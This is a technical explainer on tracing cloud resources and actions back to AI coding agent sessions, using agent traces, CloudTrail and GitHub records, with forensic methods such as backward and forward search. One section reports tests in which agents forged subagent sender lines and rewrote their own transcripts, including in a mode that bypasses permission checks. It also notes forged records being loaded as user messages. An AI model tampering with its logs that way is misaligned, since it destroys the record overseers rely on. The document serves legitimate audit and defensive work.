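Claude Code omits `parent_agent_id` for children that the main session started directly, so the field is missing here. If `child-a` started another agent, that agent's spans would have `child-a` as their `parent_agent_id`. The `full_command` field appears only if the company has turned on logging for tool details. Otherwise, the trace shows that `child-a` ran a command but not which one.

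In a Claude Code trace, the child's spans are nested inside the parent's tool call that started it. The local files keep a similar link. Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* describes a small file next to each subagent's record, with a `toolUseId` that identifies the parent's call.

A child in a separate process can join the same trace if the parent passes on its trace identifier. Anthropic says that Claude Code can pass this identifier to every shell command in the `TRACEPARENT` variable. A second copy of Claude Code launched from the shell uses the identifier when running non-interactively but ignores it in an interactive session. Claude Code doesn't pass on its export settings, so even with the right identifier, the second copy may not export its spans unless it gets those settings from elsewhere.

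Parent links alone would form a tree, but messages between agents turn it into a more general graph. Some Claude Code subagents can message other named agents in the session, so the instruction to create the bucket could have come from the second child. The parent's own input to a subagent is easier to find. Anthropic says it is only the prompt in the call that starts the subagent, unless the subagent is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation.

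Traces can also be missing, so the absence of a child agent from a trace is weak evidence that there was none. Claude Code exports no traces until someone turns the feature on, and by default it drops the data without a visible error if the export fails. OpenAI turns tracing on by default for new sessions but builds each trace only after the turn ends.

### What the research on agent traces has and lacks

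Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording and checking what agents do. They model a run as a graph with two kinds of node: things with content, such as messages and tool outputs, and events, such as tool calls and delegation steps. They also separate the links by how they came to be on record:

- The agent's software recorded an *instrumented* link during the run, such as the call with which S-602 started `child-a`.
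- A person or model worked out an *inferred* link afterwards, such as the conclusion that `child-a` created the bucket because of S-602's prompt.
- The agent itself stated a *declared* link, such as a line in the child's report that the parent had asked for the bucket.

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest. They point out that a log can show that a subagent produced a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it". To test whether it would have, an investigator has to replay the run with the message removed or changed, or track how information moved through the run. More detailed logging doesn't solve this, so they recommend recording individual steps and putting the remaining effort into replay and careful human labelling. A replay of cloud work would need an isolated account, because otherwise it could create the resources again.

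The survey found many systems that record steps, tool calls and messages, and some that try to identify the agent responsible for a failure, but much less work specifically on tracing between agents. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from the original evidence, through tools and memory, to changes in outside systems. There is also no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, and completeness is hard to establish because missing steps leave no record.

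None of the reviewed descriptions shows that a system also protects its traces from later changes. Wang and colleagues chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that have this protection.

### Finding the step behind an action

Even a complete trace can contain dozens of steps that might explain the bucket. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can find the ones that do. The system receives a run's history, one action from it and a question in ordinary language. It must find the step where the answer originated and the later steps that carried it to the action.

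One action can have several origins, so where an investigator looks depends on what they want to know. The rule that allowed the bucket may be in the company's instructions to the agent, while the name `returns-photos` may have come from Ruth's request.

To test this, Liu and colleagues built A³Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. Their method uses three small open models, none of which has to be the model that acted. Each model compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail being asked about, and measures how much each part of the history affects the choice between them. It then gives extra weight to text related to the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the method selects that step. Otherwise, another small model chooses from their top candidates.

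Liu and colleagues compared this with larger models that read the whole history and answered directly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of these on 1,041 questions kept aside for testing. The table shows how often each found the correct original step.

| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
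| Where did a value in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure affected it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The second row matters most for tracing a resource, because an investigator often needs to know who first supplied a name, a role or an account number. In 73.3% of its errors on these questions, the system chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. It might therefore identify the child agent that repeated the bucket's name instead of the parent that supplied it. A version that considered more candidates reached 51.5%, still well below Claude.

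Recovering the whole path was harder, and both systems found exactly the right set of intermediate steps for only about 30% of the questions. Human reviewers judged that 17.6% of the benchmark's original steps had a plausible alternative, so some questions have more than one reasonable answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on Who&When, an older benchmark for identifying which agent in a group caused a failure and at which step. The method identified the right agent in 58.6% of the hand-crafted examples and the exact step in 15.5%. On the automatically generated examples, it identified the agent in 46.0% and the step in 23.8%. This task is closer to tracing a child agent's resources to its parent, but the results are too weak to settle a case without a person checking them.

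The method doesn't need access to the model that acted, but it assumes that the investigator has the full visible history. If the wholesaler had lost S-602's transcript and kept only the child's, the correct origin might not be among the candidates, but the system would still select a step. Liu and colleagues say that their results describe the visible record and don't establish what caused the model's decision. The benchmark uses histories from simulated tasks such as customer service, so it doesn't test whether the method could connect a transcript to a cloud log.

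### When the instruction was only text

Suppose S-602 put its request in a GitHub issue, and a second agent read the issue and created the bucket. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) distinguishes a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information came from. The issue links the two agents only in the information graph. S-602 gave the second agent no credentials, so no identity record connects them.

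An investigator can still build a reasonable case. GitHub shows which account wrote the issue, the second agent's trace may show that it read the issue, and CloudTrail shows that the bucket was created afterwards. The case is stronger if the issue contains an unusual detail that also appears in the request, such as the bucket's exact name, and weaker if Ruth asked for the same bucket in a chat message.

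Messages inside an agent program can have a similar weakness. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests of three coding agents, none of which authenticated the sender of a subagent's report. In Codex CLI, a forged sender line looked the same as a real one. Claude Code rewrote forged headers, and Gemini CLI encoded the report so that its contents stayed separate from the real label. An investigator who finds a message in a transcript should therefore check the supposed sender's trace for a record of sending it.

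### Checking the trace against outside records

The agent's own software writes the trace, so the trace isn't independent evidence of what the agent did. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* makes the same objection to conventional logs that one party writes, stores and displays about its own behaviour. In the tests reported in *Ring-0 by Default*, the agents' own tools could modify the transcript files. Two of the three agents rewrote their transcript in a mode that bypasses permission checks. When someone resumed a session, all three loaded a forged record as a message from the user. Such a record could make it look as if Ruth had asked for the bucket.

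Sending the trace promptly to a system that the agent can't change prevents later edits, but it doesn't show that the original entries were true. For that, the investigator needs records that other systems wrote:

- CloudTrail can confirm that `agent-role/S-602` created the bucket at the time in the trace, though not which child sent the request.
- The issue itself shows which GitHub account opened it, and GitHub's audit log can show who initiated an action by GitHub's own agent. If S-602 opened the issue with Ruth's token, the account shown is Ruth's.
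- The operating system's process log, if the company keeps one, can show that the parent's program launched the child's. It can't show a subagent that ran inside the parent's process.
- The model provider's records may confirm a particular model request, because Claude Code's spans can include the request ID that Anthropic's servers returned.

The investigator should compare the trace and CloudTrail in both directions. If the trace contains a successful command to create a bucket but CloudTrail has no matching entry, the investigator should check the account, region and time before suspecting a false record. If CloudTrail shows a second bucket under S-602's role session but no span in the trace corresponds to it, the trace may be incomplete or altered, or another program may have used the same credentials.

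## How is one resource followed back to the agent across separate logs?

An investigator starts from the log entry for the resource's creation, finds the event that caused it, then finds the cause of that event, and continues until the trail reaches an agent session or runs out. As an algorithm:

1. Find the entry for the resource's creation, and note its time and principal.
2. Look for earlier events that gave this principal its credentials, such as a login.
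3. Look for earlier events that gave it its instructions, such as a code upload, a merge or a message.
4. For each event found, write down the join key (the value that ties it to the later event) and how reliable that value is.
5. If the event belongs to an agent session, stop. If no log contains an earlier event, record a gap. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new event.

Steps 2 and 3 often lead to different places. The wholesaler's export function got its credentials from Lambda, which gives `export-role` to any function configured to use it, so tracing the credentials ends at an AWS service. The function's instructions came from its code, which leads to session S-417.

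Software can already do much of step 2. AWS's *Analyze and understand IAM role usage with Amazon Detective* describes how Detective follows chains of assumed roles. In its example, a user named Sara turns off CloudTrail logging, assumes a second role and starts a server, and Detective connects all three actions to her. Detective works from AWS's records, so it could probably trace a pipeline's actions back only as far as the GitHub login. It also identifies a role session by the role's ID and the session name, which doesn't help tell pipeline runs apart if they all use the same name.

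### BackTracker

Security researchers call this method backward tracking. Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan introduced it in 2003 with BackTracker, a tool for finding out how an intruder got into a Linux computer.

BackTracker logged events through which one object on the computer could affect another, such as a process starting a second process, reading or writing a file, or receiving data from the network. The monitored system ran inside a virtual machine, and the logger ran outside, where an intruder would have had trouble reaching it.

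After an intrusion, the administrator chose a suspicious file or process as the starting point. BackTracker then read the log from the last event to the first. It kept an event only if it affected something already in the results early enough to have influenced the starting point.

Suppose a process reads file 1 at time 5, writes file X at time 6 and reads file 2 at time 7. If file X is suspicious, BackTracker keeps file 1 and drops file 2, because the process hadn't read file 2 when it wrote X. The same rule applies to cloud logs. If `nightly-export` created a key and Ruth changed the function's code the next day, her change can't have caused the key's creation. *vCause* (2026) describes a later refinement that creates a new version of an object whenever its state changes. The function before Ruth's change and the function after it would then be separate objects.

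King and Chen tested BackTracker on three real attacks against a computer they had left exposed as bait, and on a fourth attack they carried out themselves while the machine was very busy. The log of the fourth attack contained about 55.9 million events. Following dependencies backwards reduced them to 3,387, and filtering rules reduced those to 81. In all three real attacks, the result showed how the intruder had got in. Logging slowed the busy machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day.

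The filters were necessary because one thing can affect another without explaining much about it. On Linux, each new login reads a file that earlier logins wrote, so an unfiltered search connects it to all of them. But a filter can remove a real step in the attack. *Minos* (2026) makes relevance part of the definition of backward tracking, so the result includes only causal ancestors of the starting event that are also relevant to the attack. At the wholesaler, every deployment depends on whoever set up `deploy-prod`, but that person's work doesn't explain why a particular key exists.

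### What changes when several companies hold the logs

BackTracker worked with one log, one clock and one set of identifiers. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, by King, Mao and colleagues, extended it to several computers in 2005. When a process on one computer sent data to a process on another, the tool matched the sending and receiving events by the network addresses and the sequence number in the data's header.

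They tested this on twelve computers, five of which they had broken into one after another. The tool found all five and picked out 420 of 814,262 logged objects, although it needed a separate intrusion detector to decide which network traffic to follow. King and colleagues also describe a case much like the wholesaler's schedule, in which an intruder logs in and schedules a network scan for that night. Their method can connect the scan to the login through the file that holds the schedule.

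However, the trail stopped at any computer that didn't run their software, so they considered the method suitable mainly for computers under one administrator. The wholesaler can't install a logger inside GitHub or AWS, so it can join their logs only where a value passes from one system to the other and both record it.

The logs of two AWS accounts usually share the ID of the temporary key, so an investigator can use it to match their entries. In an example on AWS's security blog, this ID connects the user `jsmith` in one account to a request made under a role in a second account. The post also considers the case where an outside company owns the first account and won't share its log. The investigator can then see the ID only in the second account's log.

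For some actions that involve two accounts, AWS sends each account its own log entry and puts the same `sharedEventID` in both. No equivalent ID links GitHub's log entries to AWS's, so the trace below depends heavily on the session name.

### From the access key to session S-417

Suppose a security check on the morning of 4 March finds an access key, `AKIALEDGER01`, that nobody at the wholesaler recognises. It belongs to `ledger-reader`, the accountants' user account. In this version of the example, the wholesaler's pipeline puts its run ID in the session name. The log entries below are invented and shortened.

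The investigator first searches CloudTrail for the key's creation. The obvious place to look is the region where the company runs its functions, but that search would find nothing. Access keys belong to IAM, AWS's identity service, and AWS records IAM events in the region where IAM has its endpoint, while CloudTrail's built-in history shows one region at a time. In the right region, the investigator finds this entry:

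```
"eventTime": "2026-03-04T02:00:09Z",
"eventName": "CreateAccessKey",
"userIdentity": {
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/export-role/nightly-export",
  "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXPORT01",
  "inScopeOf": { "credentialsIssuedTo":
    "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:nightly-export" }
},
"responseElements": { "accessKey": {
  "userName": "ledger-reader", "accessKeyId": "AKIALEDGER01" } }
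```

The entry contains two key IDs. `ASIAEXPORT01` is the temporary key that made the request, and `AKIALEDGER01` is the new key. The `inScopeOf` field identifies the function, so the investigator looks for the function's creation next:

```
"eventTime": "2026-03-03T15:06:41Z",
"eventName": "CreateFunction20150331",
"userIdentity": {
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/deploy-prod/8841",
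  "accessKeyId": "ASIADEPLOY01"
},
"responseElements": { "functionArn":
  "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:nightly-export" }
```

Before going further back, the investigator checks that nobody changed the function's code or settings, or deleted and recreated the function, between 15:06 and 02:00. The log contains no such events. The entry for the schedule also contains `ASIADEPLOY01`, so the code and its trigger came from the same login. A search for that temporary key finds the login:

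```
"eventTime": "2026-03-03T15:05:58Z",
"eventName": "AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
"userIdentity": { "userName": "repo:wholesaler/orders:ref:refs/heads/main" },
"requestParameters": { "roleSessionName": "8841" },
"responseElements": { "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIADEPLOY01" } }
```

Here the trail leaves AWS. The investigator opens run 8841 of the `orders` repository on GitHub, then the commit that it deployed, and then the pull request that the commit merged:

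```
run 8841, attempt 1     started 2026-03-03T15:04:20Z
  actor: owen           commit: 7be1f02

commit 7be1f02          Merge pull request 57

commit c93a5d8          author: coding-agent
  Add nightly export of orders
  Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the log of session S-417)
```

The key therefore leads to S-417 through eight links, each with one of three grades. An *exact identifier* is a value that a platform issued for one thing only. A value that is *unique by configuration* identifies a single thing only because the company set it up that way. A link *inferred from timing* has no shared value, so the investigator chooses the event that happened at the right moment.

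| Link | Join key | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access key to the entry for its creation | `AKIALEDGER01` | Exact identifier |
| That entry to the function | The function's `arn` | Exact identifier |
| Function to the entry for its creation | The function's `arn` | Exact identifier, once the investigator has ruled out a recreated function |
| That entry to the login | `ASIADEPLOY01` | Exact identifier |
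| Login to the pipeline run | `8841` | Unique by configuration |
| Run to the merge commit | `7be1f02` | Exact identifier |
| Merge commit to the agent's commit | `c93a5d8`, listed in pull request 57 | Exact identifier |
| Agent's commit to the session | The address in the trailer | Exact identifier, if the commit's signature is valid |

Finally, the investigator reads the code in `c93a5d8`. If it contains a request to create a key for `ledger-reader`, the code confirms what the identifiers suggest. If it doesn't, one of the links is wrong or the code got the request from somewhere else, such as a setting or a downloaded file.

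### When only the time connects two records

With a fixed session name, the link between the login and the run would depend on timing. Suppose that 240 unrelated runs a day share one deployment role, and that the investigator can narrow the login down to a ten-minute window. A day has 1,440 minutes, so besides the right run, the window contains on average

240 × 10 ÷ 1,440 = 1.67 unrelated runs.

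If runs start independently and at a steady rate, their number in any window follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting such events. The probability that the window contains no unrelated runs is then

e^(−1.67) = 0.19.

Timing alone singles out the right run only 19% of the time. Picking at random from the runs in the window would be right about 49% of the time.

Real deployments cluster in working hours, which puts more unrelated runs in the same time window. If all 240 runs took place within eight hours, a ten-minute window would contain five unrelated runs on average, and the probability of none would be below 1%. With runs spread over the whole day, a one-minute window would contain no unrelated runs 85% of the time. But a run can sign in to AWS at any point while it is active, so the investigator can use such a narrow window only if the pipeline's own log records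 the time of the login step.

However many runs share the role, an investigator can tell which one created `nightly-export` from a run number in the session name or a line in one run's output that reports creating it.

Uncertainty also builds up along a chain. If each of five independent links has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 77% chance of being right (0.95⁵). For the whole chain to reach 95%, each link would need to be about 99% certain. These percentages are illustrative, since investigators rarely have a measured error rate for a link.

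The links may not be independent either. If one machine's clock is an hour slow, every timing link that relies on it can fail. Strong links don't make up for a weak one. A chain with seven certain links and one random pick from the ten-minute window is right only about 49% of the time, so it makes sense to put most of the effort into the weakest link.

### Clocks, late entries and retries

CloudTrail's `eventTime` is when AWS completed the request, according to the clock of the machine that handled it. AWS says its services generally synchronise their clocks over the network, but a company's own build server or a developer's laptop may be less accurate. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, reports a check of 355 computers on a university network, five of which had clocks more than a year slow. Automatic synchronisation has probably made such large errors rarer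 since. An investigator can easily check whether two clocks agree by comparing the times recorded for an event that appears in both logs, such as the login to AWS.

Mismatched time zones can cause a larger error than a bad clock. CloudTrail uses UTC, while a build server may write local time. Some systems also record events late. In one of Casey's examples, an intrusion detector logged a network event 17 seconds after it happened.

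AWS doesn't write the entries in a CloudTrail file in any specific order, so the investigator has to sort them by `eventTime`. Sorting may still not show which of two requests in the same second came first, because AWS's sample entries give the time only to the second.

An entry can also be missing because it hasn't arrived yet. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes but doesn't guarantee it. If a company misconfigures its log storage, CloudTrail keeps trying for 30 days to deliver the files.

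CloudTrail may also deliver the same event twice. AWS gives both copies the same `eventID`, so the investigator can remove the duplicate. When a request is retried, however, each attempt is a separate event with its own ID. Suppose the pipeline sends a request to create a bucket, loses its connection before the response arrives, and retries. CloudTrail may then show a successful request followed by one that failed because the bucket already existed, while the pipeline's log shows only the failure. The trace should still start from the successful request.

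Records of a resource's state can omit changes. For example, AWS offers a history of each resource's configuration, but if several users change a resource in quick succession, the history may keep only the final state. AWS warns that it may then be impossible to match each change to a user.

### Reporting a chain with a gap

A strict backward search fails when a record is missing. For *SherAgent* (2026), Li, Shen and colleagues worked with the security team of a large internet company, where 11.4% of cases had missing log data. They tested several tools on 50 cases with complete logs and 125 with gaps. DepImpact, a strict backward tracer, found how the attack began in all 50 complete cases but in none of the 125 with gaps.

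SherAgent, the tool that Li and colleagues built, uses a language model to search for other evidence when a log record is missing. In one case, the log had no record of Python running a malicious script. SherAgent found the script's name in a command, identified the text file it had been renamed from, and traced that file to its download. It succeeded in 110 to 113 of the 125 cases with gaps, depending on the trial. When it connects two events without a direct link, it labels the connection a "potential correlation". The tests used logs of processes, files and network traffic, so they don't show how well the method would connect GitHub logs to AWS logs.

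The label matters because a tool can also fill a gap with a wrong answer. Li and colleagues included 25 cases that nobody could solve from the available logs. SherAgent reported success in two or three of them, while the company's earlier tool, also based on a language model, did so in 17 to 22. The comparison is unfair to the earlier tool because they chose cases in which it had already reported a false success. But even two or three false successes in 25 are too many to accept a completed chain without checking it.

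A report should also separate what the investigator observed from what they concluded. *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) gives the example of an expert who writes that two people didn't communicate, when the expert knows only that the search found no communications. Similarly, "no pipeline run created this function" is a stronger claim than "no run in GitHub's list matches this login". The company may have lost the run's record, someone may have deleted it, or the login may have come from somewhere else.

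Casey also offers a seven-point scale for the strength of evidence, from C0 for evidence that contradicts known facts to C6 for evidence that is tamper-proof and fits the explanation extremely well. A single source that is easy to tamper with gets C2. This scale is separate from the three grades for links. For example, the trailer in an unsigned commit is a precise join key but weak evidence until a second source, such as GitHub's audit log, confirms it.

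If the wholesaler had used a fixed session name, its report on the access key might read:

> The function `nightly-export` created the key at 02:00:09 UTC on 4 March (exact identifier). A pipeline run from the main branch of `orders` created the function (exact identifier), but AWS's log does not show which run. Three runs were active at the time of the login, and the two systems' clocks agree to within two seconds. Two of the runs deployed code from before pull request 57, which added the function. The third, run 8841, deployed pull request 57, so the records fit it much better than either of the others. Agent session S-417 wrote the code in pull request 57 (exact identifier, signed commit).

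If the investigator can't narrow the three runs down to one, they should report the trace only as far as the last confirmed point, a login from the main branch of `orders`. They can then list the three runs as candidates and name the missing record that would identify the right one, such as the output of each run. If that record still exists, the company should save it before GitHub deletes it.

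## How are all of an agent's indirect resources found, and where should the search stop?

An investigator finds an agent's indirect resources with a forward search, which starts from the agent's session and follows its effects through the logs until nothing new turns up. The search should stop where the records end, or where the only remaining connection is a component the agent shares with everyone else. It should continue past a person's approval, because the approved resource still came from the agent's work.

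Tracing one access key back to session S-417 showed where that key came from. After an incident, the wholesaler also needs a list of everything else S-417 left behind, including resources nobody has noticed.

### The forward search

The method has four steps:

1. List everything that the session created, changed or started, such as commits, messages, cloud resources and child agents.
2. For each item, find the activities that used it afterwards, such as a pipeline run that read a commit.
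3. Add whatever those activities created, changed or started.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new items until a pass adds nothing.

Things that the session only read stay off the list, because reading a file doesn't change it. For S-417, the search might go like this:

| Pass | New items | Where the investigator finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Commit `c93a5d8` and pull request 57 | The session log on GitHub |
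| 1 | The function `nightly-export` and its schedule, through pipeline run 8841 | CloudTrail, under `deploy-prod/8841` |
| 2 | The bucket and the access key `AKIALEDGER01` | CloudTrail, under `export-role/nightly-export` |
| 3 | Nothing, if nobody has used the key to create or change anything | CloudTrail, under the key's ID |

King and colleagues added forward tracking to BackTracker in 2005. In one test, they released a worm on four web servers. Starting from an alarm on one server, their tool traced the worm back to the server where it had entered, then forward to the other two infected servers. Its graphs contained 171 of the 95,943 logged objects.

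The order of events matters in this direction too. *ProGQL* (2025) presents a query system for such searches. It treats a later event as dependent on an earlier one if the earlier event's target is the later event's source and the earlier event started before the later one ended. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to groups of AI agents, where a task is tainted only if it used something after that thing became tainted. So if S-417's change reached the main branch at 15:04, a run that read the files at 14:50 stays off the list.

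A log holds a finite number of events, so the search always ends, but the list of resources can be out of date by the next morning because the wholesaler's function runs again at two. In the workflows that Zhan and colleagues tested, a late alarm still left time to prevent 76 harmful actions. Agents had issued only 1 of them when the alarm fired, and the rest would come from work that hadn't run yet. The investigator should therefore save a copy of the schedule, switch off the original, and search once more.

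The starting list can be incomplete as well, because an agent's own trace may not show what its scripts did on the machine. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It marks each process that the agent starts, each file that a marked process writes, and each process that later reads a marked file, even if the agent didn't start that process. In a controlled test, it recovered a chain that passed through a file and was missing from the agent software's trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. The monitor also marks a parent process when a marked child ends, even if no data passed between them, so a mark shows only a possible effect.

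### Describing the search as a graph

*PROV DM*, from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), provides a standard vocabulary for this kind of record. It distinguishes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a commit or a bucket. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as an agent session or a pipeline run. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility, so the term covers Ruth and the wholesaler as well as AI agents, and can also cover the roles in the example.

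In slightly simplified notation, the main part of the example looks like this:

```
used(session S-417, Ruth's request)
wasGeneratedBy(commit c93a5d8, session S-417)
wasAssociatedWith(session S-417, coding-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(coding-agent, Ruth)

used(run 8841, commit c93a5d8)
wasGeneratedBy(nightly-export, run 8841)
wasAssociatedWith(run 8841, deploy-prod)

used(function run on 4 March, nightly-export)
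wasGeneratedBy(AKIALEDGER01, function run on 4 March)
wasAssociatedWith(function run on 4 March, export-role)
```

A forward search goes from an entity to the activities that `used` it, and from those activities to the entities they generated. It should not follow `wasAssociatedWith` or `actedOnBehalfOf`. The role `deploy-prod` is linked to every deployment, so following `wasAssociatedWith` from run 8841 would add all of the company's deployments to the list. Following `actedOnBehalfOf` through Ruth would add the work of every other agent she uses. Zhan and colleagues make the same choice. Their system records which agent gave authority to which, but it spreads taint only through data and shared conversations.

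However, if S-417 changed the role itself, the new permissions are an entity that the session generated, and the search should include any run that relied on them.

The graph can still connect things that have little to do with each other. W3C points out that an activity may use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. Its example is an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. Run 8841 read the whole configuration, so if it also created a queue that Owen had described in another file, the graph would place Owen's queue downstream of the agent's commit. Everything the search finds is therefore only a candidate until the investigator checks whether the agent's own lines led to it.

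### Dependency explosion

A busy shared component can leave too many candidates to check. Researchers who study system logs call this dependency explosion. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the assumption that a program's output depends on all of its earlier inputs. For example, if someone leaves a browser open all day, each download seems to depend on every website visited before it.

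A forward search can also return too many resources when an agent changes shared infrastructure code. Suppose the wholesaler has a base module that 200 stacks use, and each stack contains 30 resources. In session S-640, the agent adds a log bucket to the module, and over the next week every stack adopts the new version. All 200 deployments used a file that the agent changed, so a simple forward search returns 200 × 30 = 6,000 resources, although the agent's change created only 200 of them. If other systems depend on those stacks, the next pass adds them too.

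*SLEUTH* (2018), which reconstructs attacks from operating system logs, reports that a naive forward search produced graphs with millions of edges (links between items). A refined search made them 100 to 500 times smaller, but even a 500-fold reduction would leave 2,000 edges in a graph that began with a million. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which managers of security products put the ideal at around 10 to 100 edges.

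Finer-grained recording addresses the cause of the problem. King and colleagues had this problem with email because their tool assumed that every message a mail program had read affected everything the program did next. They modified the program to report which message the user was reading, and could then trace a virus to a single email. Few companies can do this widely. Hassan and colleagues note that such methods require source code changes, training runs or a modified kernel, and that software licences often prohibit changing the source code. *HADES* (2024) instead divides the records by logon session, which is coarser but also works across machines.

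Cloud logs already divide activity into some useful units, such as agent sessions, pipeline runs and individual function runs. For the base module, the investigator can go one level further and read what each of the 200 deployments created. Selecting only the output lines that name the new log bucket reduces the candidates from 6,000 to 200.

Another remedy is to ignore links that carry little influence, as BackTracker's filters do. In an example from *HOLMES* (2018), a program that archives old log files becomes a descendant of an attack because the attacker's process wrote to one of those files. A cloud investigator could reasonably ignore a monitoring tool that reads every resource in the account. A backup service that routinely copies every bucket is harder to ignore, because its copies of the agent's export contain customers' orders and the company may need to delete those copies.

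Ranking paths by rarity has produced some of the best-known results. Hassan and colleagues built a system that scores each event by how rarely similar events have happened in the company, then combines the scores along each path. In a test on 364 alerts, 50 from simulated attacks and the rest false alarms, it cut the false alarms by an estimated 84% and produced graphs about 100 times smaller than earlier tools did. *SPARSE* (2024) objects that the method's performance depends on whether its profile of normal activity covers all harmless behaviour.

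Rarity is also a poor guide to an agent's resources because the agent's changes go through the company's usual pipeline, and 200 identical buckets look like routine work. Ranking can help an investigator find a dangerous resource sooner, but it shouldn't decide which resources are on the list. *After the Breach* (2024) describes a tool, PrioTracker, that uses its scores to choose which path to follow next. This suits an inventory better, as long as the investigator eventually returns to the low-scoring paths.

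*SLEUTH* also lets an analyst exclude anything beyond a chosen distance from the suspicious starting points. This distance depends partly on how trustworthy each item is. A plain limit on the number of links would work badly for agents. The access key, for example, is five links from S-417, so an investigator who set a limit of four would keep the function but miss the key.

In more recent work, language models make these decisions. In *Minos*, one model proposes where to look next, and another checks how many events a query would return before fetching them, so that a busy component doesn't return too many. Over 14 attack scenarios, it found 92% of the relevant events on average, and 64% of what it returned was relevant. Its graphs were 49% more compact than those of earlier methods. However, it searches only backwards. An inventory with the same success rate would also miss 8 resources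 in every 100, any of which could be a working key.

These results come mostly from operating system logs, so they are only a rough guide to cloud logs. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025) notes that the earlier work it reviews leaves out the audit logs of orchestration software such as Kubernetes.

### Applying the but-for test

Some resources have a genuine link to the agent, but people may still disagree about whether they count. Lawyers often approach such questions with the but-for test: would this have happened but for the agent's action? Hu and colleagues express a similar idea as a difference between two probabilities:

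contribution = P(outcome, given what happened) − P(outcome, if the party's decisions are taken out)

A contribution of 1 means the outcome depended entirely on that party, and 0 means the party made no difference. Hu and colleagues call this measure a theoretical anchor because nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise. The measure gives a clear answer in simple cases but has problems in four common situations.

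The function wouldn't exist without both the agent's code and Owen's approval of S-417's pull request, so each has a contribution of 1. The test therefore correctly keeps the function on the agent's list, even though Owen approved the change. However, the test also counts Ruth, who asked for the export, and whoever set up the pipeline years ago, and it can't measure whose part mattered most.

Owen might instead read a sales summary by S-417, decide that the company needs a larger database, and set one up himself. The database may pass the but-for test, but the agent supplied neither the instructions nor the configuration. Wang and colleagues separate evidence that supports a decision from steps that merely influence it. An investigator can similarly put the database on a separate list of things the agent influenced.

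**The agent altered something that already existed.** Suppose session S-655 raises the size of a server group from four to six. The group would exist without the agent but wouldn't have six servers, so whether it counts as the agent's depends on how the investigator words the question. The investigator can avoid this ambiguity by using PROV, which allows a changed thing to be treated as a new entity. W3C uses the example of a car in Boston, which may be a different entity from the same car in Cambridge. Under this approach, only the six-server version of the group belongs on the agent's list.

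A month later, though, the group may have replaced all six servers. Two of the current servers exist because of the agent, but no log can show which two, because the servers are interchangeable.

**The resource would have existed anyway.** Session S-602 had a bucket made for photographs of returned goods on Monday. Owen had already prepared a pull request for a similar bucket and would have merged it on Tuesday. The bucket under investigation still came from S-602, since Owen's would have been a different one, possibly with different access settings. The test suggests that the agent made no difference only because the company would have had a similar bucket by Tuesday evening without it. What Owen would have done is relevant to how much harm the agent caused, if the investigator can establish it at all.

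The but-for test can miss a resource when either of two sessions would have been enough to create it. For example, a scaling rule adds a server if a queue holds more than 1,000 messages at the hourly check, and sessions S-671 and S-672 each put in 1,500. If only one of them had run, the queue would still have held 1,500 messages and the rule would still have added the server. Under the but-for test, neither session caused the server, even though it wouldn't exist if neither had run. The investigator can fix this by testing what would have happened without both sessions, and should then put the server on both sessions' lists.

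The formula from Hu and colleagues has the same flaw if a different company runs each agent, because each company's contribution is then 0. If one company runs both, removing its decisions removes both sessions, so its contribution is 1.

### Three questions to keep apart

Many arguments about where to stop the search mix up three questions: which resources came from the agent's action, which ones the company should remove, and who is responsible. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between recovering an agent's actions and attributing responsibility for them, which it lists as two of five conditions for a sound audit.

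| Resource | On the agent's list? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The function that Owen approved | Yes | Remove it if the agent was following malicious instructions |
| The server group that grew from four to six | Only the new version | Restore the old size and keep the group |
| The bucket that Owen would have made anyway | Yes | Check its settings and probably keep it |
| The server that two sessions caused | Yes, for both sessions | Remove it once the queue no longer needs it |

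A resource on the list may still be worth keeping. In one of the tests by Zhan and colleagues, a faulty schedule affected a smart-home assistant that answered questions and controlled a lamp. Stopping the assistant protected the lamp but ended the answers. Their more selective method removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. This blocked every faulty command after the alarm, and the assistant kept answering questions. Most of those answers were still tainted, about 33 in each run with a late alarm, but the researchers had decided beforehand that only the lamp needed protection.

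Undoing the original change may not remove everything that came from it. If Owen reverts S-417's commit, the next Terraform run destroys the function and the schedule, but the bucket and the access key remain because no file described them. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a rollback is limited in scope unless downstream agents and other downstream components also pass tests afterwards.

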